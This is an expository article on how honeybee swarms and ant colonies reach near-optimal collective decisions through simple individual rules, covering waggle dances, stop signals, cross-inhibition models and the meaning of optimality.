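# Near-optimal collective decisions from simple individual rules in social insects

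## Insect colonies as decision-makers and the meaning of near-optimal

In late spring or early summer, a crowded honeybee colony divides. The old queen leaves with a large part of the workforce, and about 10,000 bees cluster on a branch near the old nest. Most of them stay still while a few hundred of the oldest workers fly out to inspect hollow trees and gaps in old walls. After some hours or days, these workers choose one cavity, and the whole swarm flies to it. They are called scouts, a term for any worker that searches for and inspects possible nest sites or food sources. No scout inspects every candidate, and the queen takes no part in the choice.

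Ant colonies have to choose between options when they move to a new nest or pick a route to food. Jeanson, Dussutour and Fourcassié (2012), in *Key Factors for the Emergence of Collective Decision in Invertebrates*, call it a collective decision when a group picks one of several mutually exclusive options and stays together as it does so. Each insect acts on a little local information, often by a very simple rule, yet colonies usually end up in the better nest or on the shorter path. Researchers often describe such results as optimal or near-optimal, terms that can mean several different things.

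### Swarms, emigrations and trails

Honeybees (*Apis mellifera*) found new colonies by swarming. *How Honeybees Find a Home* (Seeley 1982) describes the sequence. Crowding prompts the workers to rear new queens, and before the first one emerges, the mother queen leaves with about half of the colony's 30,000 or so workers. (Seeley's later account, Northern Woodlands' *Honeybee House Hunting*, puts the share at two-thirds.) Scouts make up roughly 5 per cent of the swarm and search as far as 10 kilometres from the old nest, sometimes farther. A scout that finds a promising cavity returns and performs a waggle dance on the backs of the other bees. The dance indicates the site's direction and distance, and she repeats it more often for a better site. Other scouts follow the dance, fly out to inspect the cavity and may then dance for it too. Once enough scouts (a quorum) have gathered at one site,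 they return and rouse the rest of the swarm for flight.

A swarm's choice of nest site affects whether it survives the winter. Honeybees stay active in the cold, pressing together into a ball and shivering to produce about 40 watts of heat. This takes 18 to 27 kilograms of honey, which they store over the summer. A colony starves if its cavity is too small to hold that much. A very large cavity may be hard to heat, and a wide entrance lets in the wind. After moving in, bees can seal cracks with tree resin and throw out damp debris, but they cannot change the cavity's volume or the height of its entrance above the ground, so the scouts have to get those right beforehand.

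Even so, Seeley (2017) reports in *Life-history traits of wild honey bee colonies living in forests around Ithaca* that only 23 per cent of first-year colonies survive the winter, compared with 84 per cent of established ones. Nest choice cannot explain the whole gap, because a new colony usually has to build its combs from nothing and fill them in one summer, wherever it lives. But a new colony has so little to spare that a poor cavity could be fatal.

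Rock ants, of the genus *Temnothorax*, live in hollow acorns, rotten twigs and cracks in rock. Their colonies are small enough for researchers to tag every worker. Chan, Weinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*, report that colonies of one North American species average about 80 workers and range from 10 to 350. The English colonies studied in *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* had between 80 and 200 workers.

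When homes like these fall apart, the colony emigrates. *Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants* describes the process. Scouts search the surroundings, and one that finds a suitable site goes back and leads a single nestmate to it. In this slow process, called a tandem run, the follower keeps touching the leader's abdomen with her antennae. The recruit inspects the site independently and may lead a tandem run of her own. When the number of ants in the new nest reaches a quorum, the scouts switch from leading nestmates to carrying them and the brood, which is much faster.

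Part of the danger for the ants comes from the move itself. A group that fails to coordinate may break up on the way, a risk central to *The influence of the few*, and a colony that delays leaves its queen and brood in a ruined nest. A wrong choice can be corrected, but this requires a second emigration. Jeanson and colleagues note that rock ants keep surveying sites after they settle and can move again if they find a better one.

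Trail-laying ants, such as the black garden ant (*Lasius niger*) and the Argentine ant (*Linepithema humile*), recruit nestmates with pheromone, a chemical signal. A scout that has found food worth exploiting lays a pheromone trail as she walks back to the nest. Nestmates follow the trail to the food and add their own pheromone on the way home, so the trail grows stronger and draws more ants. This is positive feedback, in which support for an option attracts more support. Food depletion and pheromone evaporation limit it, according to *Social attraction mediates collective foraging decisions in invasive yellow-legged hornets* (Lacombrade, Doussot and colleagues, 2026). Trails suit big colonies because one trail reaches many ants at once. *Comparing simulation and physical kilobots performance in two ant-inspired foraging behaviours* notes that tandem running occurs mainly in small colonies.

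When a trail-laying colony chooses a poor path or food source, it wastes the time and energy of every forager that follows the trail, but the mistake seldom kills the colony. The waste can persist through lock-in, in which positive feedback keeps the colony on its established trail after a better option appears.

### From Lindauer's swarm to self-organization

Research on how swarms make decisions began in Munich in May 1949, when Martin Lindauer found a swarm in a bush outside the city's Zoological Institute. Lindauer was a young biologist who worked with Karl von Frisch, the decoder of the waggle dance. The bees dancing on the swarm's surface carried none of the pollen that foragers might have carried, and many were black with soot or red with brick dust. Lindauer came to suspect that they had been searching the ruins of the bombed city for somewhere to live.

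Lindauer spent the next six years finding out. He put a spot of paint on each new dancer, used a compass and a stopwatch to read the direction and distance from her dance, marked the place on a map and went to look. In a few cases he found his painted bees there, inspecting a hollow tree or a crack in a wall. *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms*, by Seeley, Kirk Visscher and Kevin Passino (American Scientist, 2006), summarizes what he established. Only a few hundred of the thousands of bees took part. Their dances at first pointed to many sites, but the number fell hour by hour until one remained, and the swarm then flew to it. Sometimes Lindauer managed to run beneath the swarm and see where it landed.

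Nearly all later work starts from Lindauer's 1955 paper, and Seeley, Kühnholz and Seeley (2002), in *An early chapter in behavioral physiology and sociobiology*, rank him among the major figures of behavioural science in post-war Germany. But he recorded only each scout's first dance, a limit that mattered later because his notes showed which sites had supporters but not how a bee's dancing changed from one trip to the next. Seeley took up the problem again in the 1970s, and from the mid-1990s his group filmed every dance of individually labelled bees.

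The question was what produced the agreement Lindauer had described. Earlier writers had credited the coordination of insect colonies to a queen who gave orders, or to a "spirit" or "soul" of the hive. William Morton Wheeler's term "superorganism", from the early twentieth century, named the phenomenon but did little to explain it. Jeanson and colleagues date the move away from such accounts to the early 1980s, when Jean-Louis Deneubourg and Jacques Pasteels in Brussels used simulations and equations to show how colony-level patterns can arise from workers that follow simple rules, rely on local information and affect one another.

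### Simple rules and the task they have to solve

Such a rule is a rule of thumb: a simple behavioural rule that uses little information and usually gives a good result. A small example comes from cockroaches, which are not social insects in the sense that bees and ants are, but which gather under shelters. Their rule is to be less likely to leave a shelter the more cockroaches are in it. Jeanson and colleagues write the probability that an insect leaves in a given second as

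Q = σ / (k + X^η)

where X is the number of insects in the shelter, k is the attractiveness of the shelter itself, σ sets the general level of restlessness and η governs how strongly the insects respond to company. With the values they use (σ = 0.06, k = 6, η = 2), a cockroach on its own leaves with a probability of about 0.0086 per second. With ten in the shelter the figure is about 0.0006, some fifteen times lower. In simulations with two identical shelters, that difference is enough to bring most of a group of 26 together under one of them. Chance decides which. If η is zero, company makes no difference and the group splits about evenly.

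In the model, positive feedback produces agreement even when the options are identical, so agreement alone does not show that a colony has chosen well. Crowding at the better option does not prove a collective decision either. When one shelter is ten times as attractive as the other, the simulated insects crowd into it even with η at zero, each following its own preference. Jeanson and colleagues therefore insist that experimenters first offer a group two identical options.

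Swarms and emigrating ants face a best-of-n choice, in which they must agree on the best of n options that differ in quality. Seeley and Buhrman (2001), in *Nest-site selection in honey bees*, use nearly the same phrase for a decision rule, which is to sample some number of alternatives and then take the best. They say this rule is sensible for a swarm because the bees do not know at the outset how many cavities there are, how much these vary or in what order they will turn up. Cavities also stay where they are, so scouts can keep several under consideration at once, and finding one more candidate takes little extra effort when hundreds of scouts are already searching. If each further search took a lot of effort, or if cavities disappeared soon after their discovery, a swarm would do better to take the first one that met some minimum standard.

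In a best-of-n choice, n is the number of options the scouts have found, typically a dozen or more for a swarm. These may not include the best cavity in the forest, so a swarm can choose the best site its scouts found and still move into a mediocre home. A full assessment of its performance has to cover the search as well as the choice.

Choosing well also takes time, because a single inspection gives a scout only a rough idea of a site's quality. If the errors of separate inspections are independent, the error in their average shrinks with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many inspections. This creates a speed–accuracy trade-off, in which quicker decisions are wrong more often. How much accuracy is worth waiting for depends on the situation. *Collective decision-making in microbes* gives the example of relocating bees and ants, which may reasonably settle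 for less than the best site if their home is damaged and bad weather is coming. For rock ants, group cohesion also matters, and *Improving Decision Speed, Accuracy and Group Cohesion through Early Information Gathering* considers it alongside speed and accuracy. A colony can decide quickly and correctly but still fail to stay together.

### Optimal by what measure

The word "optimal" means nothing until someone has named a criterion, a set of available strategies and a model of the environment.

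The criterion matters most visibly in foraging. Optimal foraging theory holds that animals forage to maximize some currency, and *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* gives two that researchers have matched to real animals, the net rate of energy gain for starlings and net energetic efficiency for honeybees. These currencies can favour opposite choices, so whether a forager counts as optimal can depend on which one the observer uses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trip to a distant patch of flowers yields 100 joules, uses 20 and takes 10 minutes, while a trip to a near patch yields 50, uses 5 and takes 8 minutes. The distant patch gives the higher net rate, 8 joules a minute against 5.6, but the near patch gives the higher efficiency, a net gain of 9 joules per joule used against 4.

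Whether a decision is near-optimal depends on the set of strategies it is compared with. A surveyor with a tape measure could rank a dozen cavities almost without error, but bees can't measure cavities that way. Seeley and Buhrman describe a swarm as having bounded rationality, meaning among other things that it lacks complete knowledge of the possible sites. A swarm that does poorly compared with the surveyor may still do extremely well compared with every procedure that scouts could carry out with their own senses in a few days.

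The best procedure for choosing a nest depends on how common good cavities are, how noisy the inspections are and how much each hour of delay harms the colony. Even the sequential probability ratio test, the standard statistical method for deciding between two hypotheses, is optimal only under stated conditions of this kind.

"Near-optimal" means close to the best achievable score on a stated criterion, under stated assumptions, and the choice of score can change how close a colony appears to come. Suppose a colony picks the best of several nests in seven trials out of ten and otherwise picks one that is 95 per cent as good. It scores 70 per cent on correct choices but 98.5 per cent on the average quality of the nests it chooses, relative to the best available.

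### Choosing well, choosing optimally and optimizing

Writers on social insects often run together three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that the colony chooses well compared with a modest baseline, such as a random pick or the choice of a single insect on its own. An experimenter can test this by offering options of known quality and counting how often colonies choose each one.

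Another claim is that the colony chooses as well as possible. To test this, researchers must calculate the best achievable score and compare the colony's record with it. Counting good choices is not enough, because a colony may do far better than chance and still fall well short of the best score.

Part of a colony optimizes if it compares alternatives by a standard and adjusts what happens next in favour of the better ones. This definition concerns the process rather than the result, so the colony's performance is a weak guide to whether any part of it optimizes. A ball in a bowl ends up at the lowest point without comparing any points, and a beginner at chess may carefully compare a dozen moves and still lose.

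The field's vocabulary makes it easy to confuse different claims. Seeley and Buhrman quote other biologists who had called swarms "higher-order cognitive entities" and "collective brains", and remark that nobody yet knew how well a swarm performed as a decision-maker. An optimization model that correctly predicts a colony's behaviour shows as-if optimization, meaning that the colony behaves as if it were maximizing something, whether or not anything inside it does so. According to *Foraging distance distributions reveal how honeybee waggle dance recruitment varies with landscape*, a foraging honeybee colony in effect chooses among flower patches without any bee having to compare them. The comparison might take place through interactions between bees, as a property of the whole colony. Or natural selection might have tuned the rules over many generations, in which case much of the optimizing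 happened before the swarm left its old nest.

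## Waggle dances and recruitment by nest quality

Scouts start looking for a new home before the swarm leaves its old one, earlier than biologists used to think. In *The astonishing behavioural versatility of nest-site scouts*, Seeley corrects his earlier view that they start only after the swarm has left.

A scout that finds a promising hole spends about half an hour inspecting it. According to Northern Woodlands, she makes 10 to 30 trips inside, each lasting about a minute, in which she walks 60 metres or more and crosses every inner surface. These trips let her judge the cavity's volume, its draughtiness, and the size and position of its entrance. Between trips she flies around outside, where she can judge the entrance's height above the ground.

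If the site is good enough, the scout returns to the swarm and dances in repeated circuits. In each circuit she walks straight while waggling her body (the waggle run), then loops back to her starting point (the return run). The angle of the waggle run encodes the site's direction, and the duration of the run encodes its distance. If either varied with the site's quality, other bees would fly to the wrong place.

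In July 1998 Seeley's group filmed dances on two swarms whose scouts were visiting two equally distant nest boxes, one of 40 litres and one of 15. Partway through, the researchers swapped the volumes so that they would not mistake a preference for one location for a preference for a larger cavity. Dances for the larger box averaged 35 to 38 circuits, compared with 13 or 14 for the smaller one. Scouts from the larger box danced for about twice as long and completed more circuits per second. Lindauer had written that the best sites get the liveliest dances. In the films, the return run took about 1.2 seconds in lively dances and more than 2 in sluggish ones, while the waggle runs lasted equally long in both.

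### A noisy signal

Those films provided averages for dances but no record of each bee across all her trips. In July 2007, Seeley's group marked 78 scouts at a 40-litre and a 15-litre box, over seven trials with four swarms, and counted every circuit each scout danced. Scouts danced an average of 89 circuits for the larger box and 29 for the smaller one.

Individual bees varied widely around these averages, with standard deviations of 93 and 49 circuits. One in five visitors to the good box never danced, while about half the visitors to the mediocre box did. First visits to the two boxes took about the same time (17.5 and 14.2 minutes on average), so inspection length did not explain the difference in dancing. The bees evidently judged the boxes differently, but a single bee's dancing did not reliably show which box she had seen.

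The noise matters less once several bees report on each site. The researchers drew bees at random from the two sets of records and compared their dance totals. With one bee from each site, the visitor to the larger box had danced more in 81 per cent of the pairings. With two bees from each site, the larger box had the higher total in 85 per cent of comparisons, and with six it had the higher total in all 40. These comparisons used equal numbers of bees for both sites, but at the start of a real search one site may have a single reporter and the other none, so the outcome depends heavily on how much individual bees happen to dance.

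### How fading dances magnify a difference

After her first dance, a committed scout repeatedly flies back to the site and returns to the swarm to dance again. According to American Scientist, each dance is about 15 circuits shorter than the last. Eventually she stops dancing, and soon afterwards she stops visiting the site too.

Suppose that one scout's first dance for site A has 90 circuits and another's first dance for site B has 45. If each later dance loses 15, the totals are:

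- Site A: 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 circuits
- Site B: 45 + 30 + 15 = 90 circuits

A twofold difference in the first dance has become a 3.5-fold difference in advertising. If the first dance is proportional to the quality of the site, the same goes for a twofold difference in quality. The scout from A dances longer on each trip and also makes more trips before she runs out. In general, a first dance of *f* circuits that loses *d* circuits per trip produces

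total = *f*(*f* + *d*) / 2*d*

as long as *f* is a multiple of *d*. When *f* is much larger than *d*, the total grows roughly with the square of the first dance, so doubling the first dance comes close to quadrupling the advertising. American Scientist calls the effect "nearly exponential", which overstates what a steady linear decline can do on its own.

Seeley's group measured an average loss of 15.7 circuits per return in a 2003 analysis and 17.2 in the 2007 trials. With either figure, A's advantage in the example stays between 3.4-fold and 3.5-fold.

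The example is less realistic about how long a scout keeps dancing. In the example, the scout from A dances on six successive returns, but only one of the 51 bees that danced in the 2007 trials did so, and nearly half (24) danced on a single return. The averages for that year's scouts work out at about 49 circuits on the first return from the larger box and 20 from the smaller one, a ratio of 2.5. Over all their returns, the ratio was 3.1. Repeated dancing therefore widened the gap between the boxes, but by much less than in the example.

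Recruitment widens the difference further. A bee looking for a dance to follow takes one she happens to meet rather than searching the whole swarm for the best, so each site should attract recruits roughly in proportion to its share of the dancing. In the example, A would get 315 of every 405 circuits and so about 78 per cent of the recruits. Each recruit's own dance then reflects what she found when she inspected the site. In the two swarms filmed in 1998, the larger box had about three times as many dances as the smaller one, and each of those dances was longer. Multiplying the number of dances by their length gives the larger box between six and nine times as many circuits.

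### What happens to early, mediocre finds

Every scout eventually stops dancing, so a site keeps its support only if new dancers replace the old ones. A mediocre site found early can gain a following while it has little competition, but its dancers soon stop, and their short dances recruit few replacements. If dancing did not decline over time, the first bees to find the site could advertise it indefinitely, and it would keep its early lead.

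Nevai, Passino and Srinivasan (2010), in *Stability of Choice in The Honey Bee Nest-Site Selection Process*, modeled this with mathematics resembling that of epidemics. The model's central quantity, R₀, is the number of bees that one dancer recruits before she retires, when no other bee is dancing. If R₀ is below 1, a small group of supporters dies out, as a disease does when each patient infects fewer than one other person.

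In the model each site has a quality Q between 0 and 1. The length of a dance is proportional to Q. When a bee finishes dancing, she returns to the site with probability Q and retires with probability 1 − Q, so she dances 1/(1 − Q) times on average. Multiplying the length of a dance by the number of dances gives

R₀ = K × Q / (1 − Q)

where K collects everything that does not depend on the site, such as how readily idle bees come across a dancer. The threshold at which R₀ equals 1 is Q = 1/(1 + K). Take K = 1, an invented value that puts the threshold at 0.5. A site of quality 0.4 then has an R₀ of 0.67, and each round of dancers leaves a third fewer successors. A site of quality 0.6 has an R₀ of 1.5 and grows.

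The model is simpler than a real swarm. It replaces the shortening of a scout's dances from one trip to the next with a fixed chance of retiring. Nevai and colleagues also assume that all bees judge a given site identically, which the marked scouts clearly did not. The threshold idea requires only that bees quit and that poorer sites recruit fewer replacements, so it does not depend on either simplification.

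A site can also pass the threshold on its own and still lose, because the number of uncommitted scouts is limited and a better site leaves fewer of them for its rivals. Support for a mediocre site may therefore grow in the morning and shrink in the afternoon, even though the site has not changed. *The neglected bee trees* describes the outcome as a kind of tradition, in which successive bees pass on news of the best sites while news of the inferior ones gradually disappears.

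This kind of fading is specific to house-hunting. Among 40 nectar foragers in one set of observations, 93 per cent danced after more than eight of their trips to flowers, and most danced after more than fifty. Among 86 nest-site scouts, fewer than 5 per cent danced more than eight times. The difference makes sense because a colony usually gains from working several flower patches at once but can live in only one cavity. This is true whether or not natural selection has tuned the exact rate of decline.

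### Quitting or converting

An older explanation required more of the individual scout. Lindauer had seen bees stop dancing for one site and later dance for another to which they had been recruited, and he suggested that dancers reached agreement by influencing one another. On this view, poor sites lose support because their scouts follow lively dances for better sites, visit those sites, compare them with their own and switch.

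Measuring how often this happens requires the complete dancing history of every scout. Seeley and Buhrman (1999), in *Group decision making in swarms of honey bees*, recorded it for three swarms in New York State. They made these artificial swarms by shaking bees out of hives and gluing a numbered tag to each worker, but the bees were free to choose among natural cavities in the surrounding woods. Each swarm had about 2,400 to 3,600 bees, and the numbers that danced were 47, 73 and 149. Each swarm danced for 12 to 16 hours, spread over three days.

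The three swarms considered 13, 5 and 11 sites, most of them more than a kilometre away. They chose the ninth, second and seventh sites reported, respectively, so no swarm chose the first site reported. The choice was fairly one-sided in the first two swarms, where only one site ever had more than ten dancers in a two-hour period. The third swarm was more closely contested. Site A, the first reported, took a strong early lead but lost support within hours. By the evening of the first full day, B led G by 13 dancers to 9 and by 920 waggle runs to 765. The next morning, G gained support and B lost it until rain stopped the dancing. On the last morning, every dancer advertised G, and the swarm took off just before noon.

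The records of individual bees are evidence against conversion as the main cause. Across the three swarms, 113 bees danced first for a site that eventually lost. By the final hour before take-off, none of them was still dancing for a losing site. About 70 per cent had stopped dancing altogether, and about 30 per cent had switched to the winner. Of the 156 bees that danced first for the winning site, 40 per cent had also stopped dancing for it by the final hour. Deaths do not explain the missing dancers, since only 3 of the second swarm's 47 dancers were gone when Seeley and Buhrman counted it at the end.

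The researchers also examined the 20 bees in the third swarm that had danced more than five times in one day for a single site. In 17 of them the dances tended to get shorter, and in 12 the trend was statistically significant. Six of those 12 were dancing for G, the winning site. G was a good site with a growing number of visitors, and these bees had no obvious external reason to lose interest, which suggests that a bee's motivation to dance declines on its own.

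These records could not rule out that many of the scouts that quit had first encountered a persuasive dance for another site. To check this, Seeley later observed 27 scouts, from six swarms, that had begun by dancing for a losing site. Of these, 23 stopped before they had followed a dance for any other site, so they did not stop because another dancer had led them to a better one.

Another pair of researchers tried to prevent any scout from comparing nest sites. Working in a desert where they controlled the available sites, they offered swarms two identical boxes. In three trials they caught and removed every scout that visited both boxes, and in three others they marked these scouts and released them. All six swarms reached agreement, after an average of 13.0 hours of scouting when the scouts were removed and 13.2 hours when they were released. This is good evidence that a swarm can agree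 on one site without any bee comparing two. It is weaker evidence that a swarm can choose the better site this way, because the boxes were equally good and comparing them could not have improved the choice.

In the New York swarms, a fifth to a third of the bees that started with a losing site converted. But most of the agreement came from bees dropping out while new recruits danced for the winner. Besides fading on their own, dances can end because scouts deliver stop signals, short vibrations usually given with a head-butt, that make a dancing bee more likely to stop.

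### Five boxes on Appledore Island

To test how well swarms choose a nest site, Seeley's group took them to Appledore Island, off the coast of Maine. Nobody knew how good the natural cavities in the New York woods were, but the island has almost no trees and so almost no natural nest sites. There the researchers could offer the swarms one superior box and four mediocre ones.

The researchers needed some trial and error to make a mediocre box. Enlarging the entrance from 15 to 30 or 60 square centimetres drove the scouts away almost completely. If the four inferior boxes had been that bad, the swarms would have had only one acceptable home and the test would have been trivial. Reducing the volume worked better. Swarms preferred a 40-litre box to a 15-litre one with the same entrance, but they accepted the small box when the researchers spoiled the large one. One swarm took off for the small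 box within an hour.

In the main test, each swarm had a choice of one 40-litre box and four 15-litre boxes, all about 250 metres away. There were five trials, three in 1998 and two in 2000, each with a different swarm of roughly 7,500 bees. The superior 40-litre box stood in a different position in each trial, and the people who counted scouts at the boxes every half-hour did not know which box it was.

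Four of the five swarms chose the superior box, although each had found at least one other box first. The first swarm found it last, nearly four hours after its first find. In the second trial, many bees were already visiting a mediocre box when scouts found the superior one. The third swarm found the superior box about four hours after its first find, and the fifth about two hours after. In each case, the number of scouts rose faster at the superior box than it had at the earlier finds. Slow recruitment to the mediocre boxes kept them available as fallbacks without committing the swarm before it found something better.

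A swarm that picked at random would choose correctly one time in five, and the probability of exactly four successes in five trials would be 0.0064. The swarms clearly did better than chance, but five trials are too few to show how much better. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 28 to more than 99 per cent. The result supports the claim that swarms choose well but does not establish whether they choose near-optimally.

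The test also defined quality by the bees' own preferences, so swarms could have reliably chosen a site that gave them no benefit. Later records from Seeley's hives largely remove this concern. Colonies in 40-litre hives had a 74 per cent chance of surviving the winter, compared with 28 per cent in 15-litre hives. If those figures held for the boxes on the island, swarms that chose correctly four times in five would survive 65 per cent of the time on average, compared with 37 per cent for random choice and 74 per cent for perfect choice.

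The swarm that failed, in the fourth trial, moved towards the first box its scouts had discovered. An early lead does not seem to explain this, because another box had more visitors by the end of the first day. The swarm failed because neither of the two scouts that discovered the better box danced for it, which is unusual. In the 2007 trials, 12 of the 14 bees that were first to find a box danced after their first visit, compared with 55 per cent of later visitors, and the discoverers' first dances also tended to be longer. At that rate, if scouts decided independently, two discoverers would both fail to dance only about 2 per cent of the time.

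Longer dances, repeat trips and recruitment all amplify whatever advertising a site already has, and here there was none. A swarm therefore depends on how its scouts divide their time between finding sites and advertising them. Reina, Marshall and colleagues (2016), in *Model of the best-of-N nest-site selection process in honeybees*, analysed the same kind of choice, with one superior nest among several inferior ones, and found that the ratio between these two activities was the key parameter. The ratio that helps a swarm pick out a superior site conflicts with the one that helps it choose between equally good sites. They suggest that a swarm could avoid this conflict by changing how much its scouts signal as the decision proceeds.

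## Stop signals and choice between equal sites

When two sites are equally good, fading dances and recruitment have no difference in quality to magnify. Both sites attract recruits at the same rate, so the scouts may form two camps of about equal size. If neither camp reaches a quorum, the swarm stays on its branch and uses up the honey it carried from the old nest. If one does, the swarm may leave while the scouts are still divided. *Moving without a purpose* notes that once scouts perceive a quorum at a site, they start the piping that rouses the other bees, even if dances on the cluster still point in different directions. Scouts from the two camps may then try to lead the swarm to different places, and it can break up in flight.

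In the desert trials, each of the six swarms agreed on one of two identical boxes. Chance decided which of two identical shelters the simulated cockroaches gathered under, but in the standard equations for house-hunting bees, a small chance lead shrinks again unless the scouts for each site interfere with the dancing of scouts for the other.

### Head-butts between rival camps

The stop signal was already known from honeybee foraging. *The anti-waggle dance* (Kietzman and Visscher, 2015) reports that early observers took it for a call begging for food. James Nieh later recorded 576 stop signals given to waggle dancers and saw the sender receive food only once. Nieh also pinched foragers' legs with forceps at a feeder to imitate a predator. Back in the hive, these bees were more likely to give stop signals to dancers advertising that feeder than to dancers advertising other places.

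Seeley's group looked for the stop signal on swarms. It lasts a fraction of a second and sounds like a sharp electronic beep, according to the University of Bristol's *House-hunting honey bees shed light*. In close-up recordings of 40 dancing scouts, 23 received a total of 109 stop signals from 40 different bees. A sender usually followed the dancer for about three circuits before butting her. Dancers stopped an average of 36 seconds after the signals began.

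In another 109 dances, the signals were concentrated near the end. If this were only because signals and endings both became more likely as a dance went on, long dances should have begun to receive many signals midway, but they did not. This is good observational evidence that the signals end dances.

In the main experiment, on Appledore Island, the researchers gave two swarms, one at a time, a choice of two identical nest boxes. They marked scouts at one box with pink paint and scouts at the other with yellow. Then they filmed the dances and held a microphone close to each dancer. Whenever they heard a stop signal, they noted which bee lunged at the dancer.

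While the swarms were still choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts for the other box and 24 from scouts for their own. The numbers of marked scouts could not explain so large an imbalance. At least 46 bees sent the 213 signals, so the pattern did not come from a few aggressive individuals. In two other swarms, which had only one box to consider, 26 per cent of dancers received stop signals during the decision, compared with 66 per cent when there were two boxes. The researchers used the term cross-inhibition for this behaviour, in which supporters of one option suppress supporters of another.

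Scouts no longer singled out dancers for the other site once the swarm had chosen and begun preparing to leave. Dancers then received 185 signals from scouts of the other site and 210 from scouts of their own, in line with the numbers of marked scouts. Stopping all the dances at this stage ends recruitment and helps keep the scouts on the cluster, where the swarm needs them as guides. Researchers do not know how a scout recognizes a rival during the decision. She may read the location in the dance or smell the site on the dancer. The paint is probably not the cue, because scouts also gave stop signals on swarms without paint marks.

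As Reina and colleagues point out, growing contact with stop-signallers would also shorten a scout's dances over time, so stop signals may have caused some of the decline that earlier studies attributed to fading motivation. They are unlikely to have caused all of it, since many dancers received no signals, especially when there was only one box.

The evidence that scouts direct stop signals mainly at bees dancing for the other site comes from just two swarms, and a follow-up has not clearly repeated the result. Kietzman and Visscher mention this unpublished work, which used two boxes of different volumes, and call its results puzzling. Much of the signalling was between scouts from the same box, and some signallers had visited neither box. This is a real gap in the evidence, because the explanation of how swarms break ties depends on scouts targeting the other site's dancers.

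### Why a tie persists without stop signals

The usual model divides the scouts into three groups. Let A and B be the fractions committed to each site, and U the fraction still uncommitted, so that A + B + U = 1. For two equally good sites, the equations are

dA/dt = γU + ρUA − αA − βAB

dB/dt = γU + ρUB − αB − βAB

The four terms describe the ways in which a camp gains or loses scouts:

- γU is discovery: uncommitted scouts find the site on their own and commit to it.
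- ρUA is recruitment: supporters of A win over uncommitted scouts by dancing, so the gain depends on the sizes of both groups.
- αA is abandonment: supporters give up without any outside influence.
- βAB is cross-inhibition: supporters of B give stop signals to supporters of A, who become uncommitted.

Subtracting the second equation from the first shows what happens to a small lead:

d(A − B)/dt = (A − B)(ρU − α)

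One site's lead over the other grows only if its supporters recruit scouts faster than they give up. Stop signals remove equal numbers from both camps, so they do not change the lead directly. They affect it indirectly by returning scouts to the uncommitted pool, U, where the larger camp has more dancers to recruit them.

At an exact tie, each camp has some size x, and its gains equal its losses. Putting that condition into the equation shows that a lead grows when

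βx² > γU

For a lead to grow, stop signals have to remove more scouts from each camp than independent discovery adds. Without stop signals the left side is zero, so any lead shrinks. Discovery restores the tie because it adds the same number of scouts to both camps, which increases the smaller one by a larger proportion.

Seeley's group compared three models of how the camps interact. In one, called direct switching, scouts move their support from one site to the other. Theorists had proposed it because it could, in principle, produce statistically optimal choices. But if scouts abandon sites at even a low rate, the model deadlocks between equal sites, because a camp that gains a majority also loses more scouts to the other camp.

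In another model, scouts give stop signals to any dancer they meet, including those from their own camp. This model also deadlocks, because the larger camp receives extra signals from its own members, and these cancel the advantage it would have gained from a bigger pool of uncommitted scouts.

The tie breaks only in the model in which scouts direct stop signals at their rivals, and only when the stop-signal rate exceeds a critical value. The tie then becomes unstable, and chance decides which site wins. The same model predicts that the swarm will settle on the better site if the difference in quality is large enough.

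### Waiting between poor sites and choosing between good ones

The critical rate depends on how good the two sites are. Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, analysed the model with the discovery and recruitment rates both equal to a site's value v and the abandonment rate equal to 1/v. Scouts thus commit to better sites more readily and abandon them more slowly. The stop-signal rate is the same for every site. With these rates, the tie breaks when

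β > 4v³ / (v² − 1)²

for v greater than 1. The threshold is about 3.6 for two sites of value 2 and 0.87 for two sites of value 5. For very good sites it is close to 4/v.

Suppose a swarm's stop-signal rate is 2. With two sites of value 2, the equations settle with about 41 per cent of scouts committed to each site and 19 per cent uncommitted. With two sites of value 5, they settle with 84 per cent committed to one site and 12 per cent to the other. The swarm waits in the first case and chooses at random in the second, although no scout has compared the sites or knows that they are equal. Pais and colleagues call this value-sensitive choice, because the outcome depends on how good the sites are as well as on the difference between them.

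Waiting between two poor sites can be sensible because a colony has to live in the cavity it chooses, and it gains nothing by picking one of two identical poor cavities over the other. A delay gives uncommitted scouts time to find something better. In one of the simulations by Pais and colleagues, a swarm stayed deadlocked between two poor sites until its scouts discovered a better one, which it then chose. When both sites are good, the colony gains less from searching further, so a quick random choice saves time and food.

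A swarm cannot wait indefinitely, because its bees do not forage until they have found a home. If no better site turns up, the swarm can break the deadlock by raising its stop-signal rate. In the example with two poor sites, raising the rate from 2 to 5 crosses the threshold, and the model settles with 58 per cent of scouts committed to one site and 17 per cent to the other. Pais and colleagues demonstrated such an escape in a simulation, but did not show that real swarms raise the rate this way.

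When the sites differ, strong stop signalling can also lead the colony to choose the worse one. Below a critical rate of stop signalling, the model has a single stable outcome, in which the better site has more support, though sometimes too little to reach a quorum. Above that rate, a second stable outcome appears in which the worse site wins. The smallest difference in value that guarantees the better choice grows roughly in proportion to the sites' average value, and grows faster when stop signalling is stronger. This resembles Weber's law in psychology, by which people need a larger difference to tell two heavy weights apart than two light ones.

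In *Multi-agent decision-making dynamics inspired by honeybees*, Gray, Franci and colleagues (2017) note that having two stable outcomes may benefit a swarm because, once it has moved towards one site, small changes in the sites' relative value do not reverse its decision.

The evidence that swarms behave this way is indirect. Pais and colleagues cite Seeley and Buhrman's five-box trials and suggest that the swarms must have been deadlocked between mediocre boxes until scouts found the superior one. But slow recruitment to the mediocre boxes would have left time for a late discovery even without a deadlock. A more direct test would give some swarms two equally poor boxes and others two equally good ones, then compare how long they took to decide. The model predicts that swarms with the poor pair should take longer, but it can't predict how much longer because its values are on an arbitrary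 scale.

### More than two sites

Swarms usually consider several sites at once, but the model of Pais and colleagues does not work for three sites. Reina and colleagues proved that, with the same rates, no amount of stop signalling can break a tie between three equally good sites.

This is because each camp now receives stop signals from two rivals, and a lead can grow only if a camp's recruits, minus the scouts that abandon it, outnumber its independent discoverers. When the recruitment and discovery rates are equal, a camp with a third of the scouts gains only a third as many from recruitment as from discovery. Stronger stop signalling shrinks each camp, which reduces recruitment further.

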